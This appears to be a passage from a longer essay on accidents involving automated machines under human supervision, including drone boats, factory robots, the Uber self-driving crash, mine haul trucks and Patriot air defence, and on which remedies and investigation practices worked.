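In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. In July, off California, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it from the side and jumped over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain.

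A source told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy has not published what the operators' screens showed or how long they had to react. After the collision, the Pentagon unit that had bought the technology paused a contract with one of the software suppliers. The pause limited further risk, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone corrected the cause.

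The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, investigated a death at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Alabama, in June 2016. A robot had stopped because of a fault, and a 20-year-old worker entered its fenced cell with colleagues to clear the fault. The robot restarted without warning and crushed her before she could escape.

OSHA found that Ajin had let employees enter the fenced area without cutting the power and had failed to provide padlocks to keep it off. The agency proposed penalties of about $2.5 million for Ajin and two staffing agencies. In 2020 Ajin pleaded guilty to a criminal violation, and a court put it on probation with a safety plan and an outside auditor. The fence protected people only while they stayed outside it, but the problem with the robot could be fixed only from inside.

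The best-documented failure of continuous human monitoring occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety operator had been looking at a phone and glanced up about a second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

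The board also faulted Uber. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one and, although its cars had cameras, it seldom checked whether operators were watching the road. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept the factory braking switched on.

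### What the cases have in common

In several of these cases, the person knew what the machine was doing but was wrong about what it would do next. The beliefs given in the table are partly inferred from people's actions.

| Case | What the person expected | The machine's actual state |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 | Launchers would get ready and wait for an order | In automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires |
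| TuSimple truck | The system would engage and stay in its lane | Not initialised, with an old left turn still stored |
| Water cart | The haul truck would carry on straight | Assigned to turn at an unmarked junction |
| Boarding the haul trucks | The trucks had lost contact and couldn't move | Connected, and waiting for a safety zone to clear |
| Robot cell | The robot would stay still during the repair | Still powered and able to restart |

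More practice at watching the machines would have helped little in most of these accidents. A stopped truck looks the same whether it is waiting for a signal or disabled. A light on the truck can show the difference, but the workers at the mine missed one. A physical lockout, such as a padlock on the power switch, separates the two states without relying on anyone to interpret a light.

Many of the accidents also happened during a restart or a handover. The F/A-18 was destroyed after an order to bring launchers out of standby, TuSimple's truck swerved as people tried to engage its autonomous mode, and the haul trucks and the robot moved while people were trying to get them working again. Safety cases tend to focus on whether a machine can reach a safe fallback, but they need to cover its return to operation just as carefully, because that is when people are most likely to be beside it.

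The Patriot and Uber accidents are the main cases in which supervisors did not expect the system to fail. The Army taught its crews to trust Patriot. Uber's operator was alone on a repetitive task in a car that usually drove itself, conditions similar to those in which people miss faults in laboratory experiments. The two cases call for different solutions. Closer attention could have saved the pedestrian, but the Patriot operators were already watching their screen closely, and the Tornado's crew still died.

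Other failures came from conditions that developers or operators hadn't prepared for. Uber's software had no provision for someone crossing mid-block, and Patriot's operating procedure was designed for a different kind of war. In March 2019, two driverless trucks at Jimblebar lost traction and collided, which BHP blamed on heavy rain. Nobody was nearby. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* quotes the state regulator as saying that controllers must be competent and that "it is critical that local conditions are verified". A controller in Perth would find it difficult to verify them, so the advice is useful only if someone at the pit is responsible for checking the road and has the authority to stop the trucks.

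### Which remedies worked

The most convincing remedies make the dangerous action impossible, whatever the supervisor does. TuSimple's automatic check prevents anyone from engaging a system that hasn't started properly. *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* calls the check a "technical band-aid" because it addresses only that one failure. The criticism is fair because a system can pass its startup check and still steer too sharply at 65 miles an hour. A separate limit on steering at high speed would protect against more causes of sharp turns.

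A mine in New South Wales made several physical changes after a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator. Safety Solutions' *A semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator* lists proximity detection with an automatic stop on all machinery, portable units for people on foot, a camera above the site and more distance between machines. These changes don't require an operator to remember a warning, though someone still has to carry and maintain the portable units.

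After the Tornado was lost, British officials also recommended changes that went beyond advice. These were a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a transponder check between each aircraft and a control authority after take-off. The check still depends on people, but it gives them a definite result at a fixed time, which is much easier to notice than a missing signal.

Training and procedures have a weaker record. Years after the Army changed its training, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Army had added false alarms to the curriculum without making the courses much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. The repeated incidents are therefore evidence only against small additions to training.

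Much of what DMIRS required after the haul-truck near miss relies on people following better procedures. The exception is the safe state for boarding, a mode in which the truck can't move. If workers have to put the truck into this mode, and can see that they have done so, they don't need to work out why it stopped. The international standard for these machines already requires such a mode, but the workers in this incident approached the truck without using it.

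None of these investigators measured how much a remedy reduced accidents. The absence of a second crash like TuSimple's is weak evidence that the remedy worked, because the company wound down its US trucking business within two years. The case for physical safeguards rests mainly on engineering logic and the repeated failures of the alternatives. The Patriot case also shows that a quick fix can add a new hazard, so such fixes should be tested with their users before being relied on.

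### What investigations leave out

Investigators usually examine the errors that supervisors failed to catch. Suppose machines at one site make 1,000 dangerous errors and supervisors stop 990 of them, while machines at a second site make 20 and supervisors stop ten. Both sites have ten accidents to investigate, and the reports could look much alike, even though supervisors caught 99% of the errors at the first site and 50% at the second. The near miss with the haul trucks is useful partly because a regulator investigated it even though nobody was hurt.

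Accident reports also seldom compare a machine with what it replaced. At Jimblebar, where the water cart was probably hit, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). Other changes at the mine may have contributed to the fall. Someone reading only the collision report could easily conclude that automation had made the site more dangerous.

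Investigators' findings also depend on whom they examine, and investigators who consider only the crew will tend to recommend changes to the crew. *Machine Failing* counted mentions in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The captain appears more than 70 times, while RCA, which developed the ship's Aegis combat system, doesn't appear at all.

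Hindsight also makes it easier to blame people. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because it judged there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this a clear example of hindsight bias. The board knew which track was false and could look for clues to it, but the officer had to judge the same clues within seconds, when a real missile would have been a plausible explanation for them.

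The same problem affects warnings that came years earlier. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team said the paper had "predicted everything". This is strong evidence that the risks were foreseeable. But Hawley accepts that specialists predict the kinds of error much better than their number or timing, and the paper became memorable because its predictions came true. To judge how clear the warning was in 1992, a reviewer would also have to read the other warnings the Army received at the time, including those about failures that never happened.
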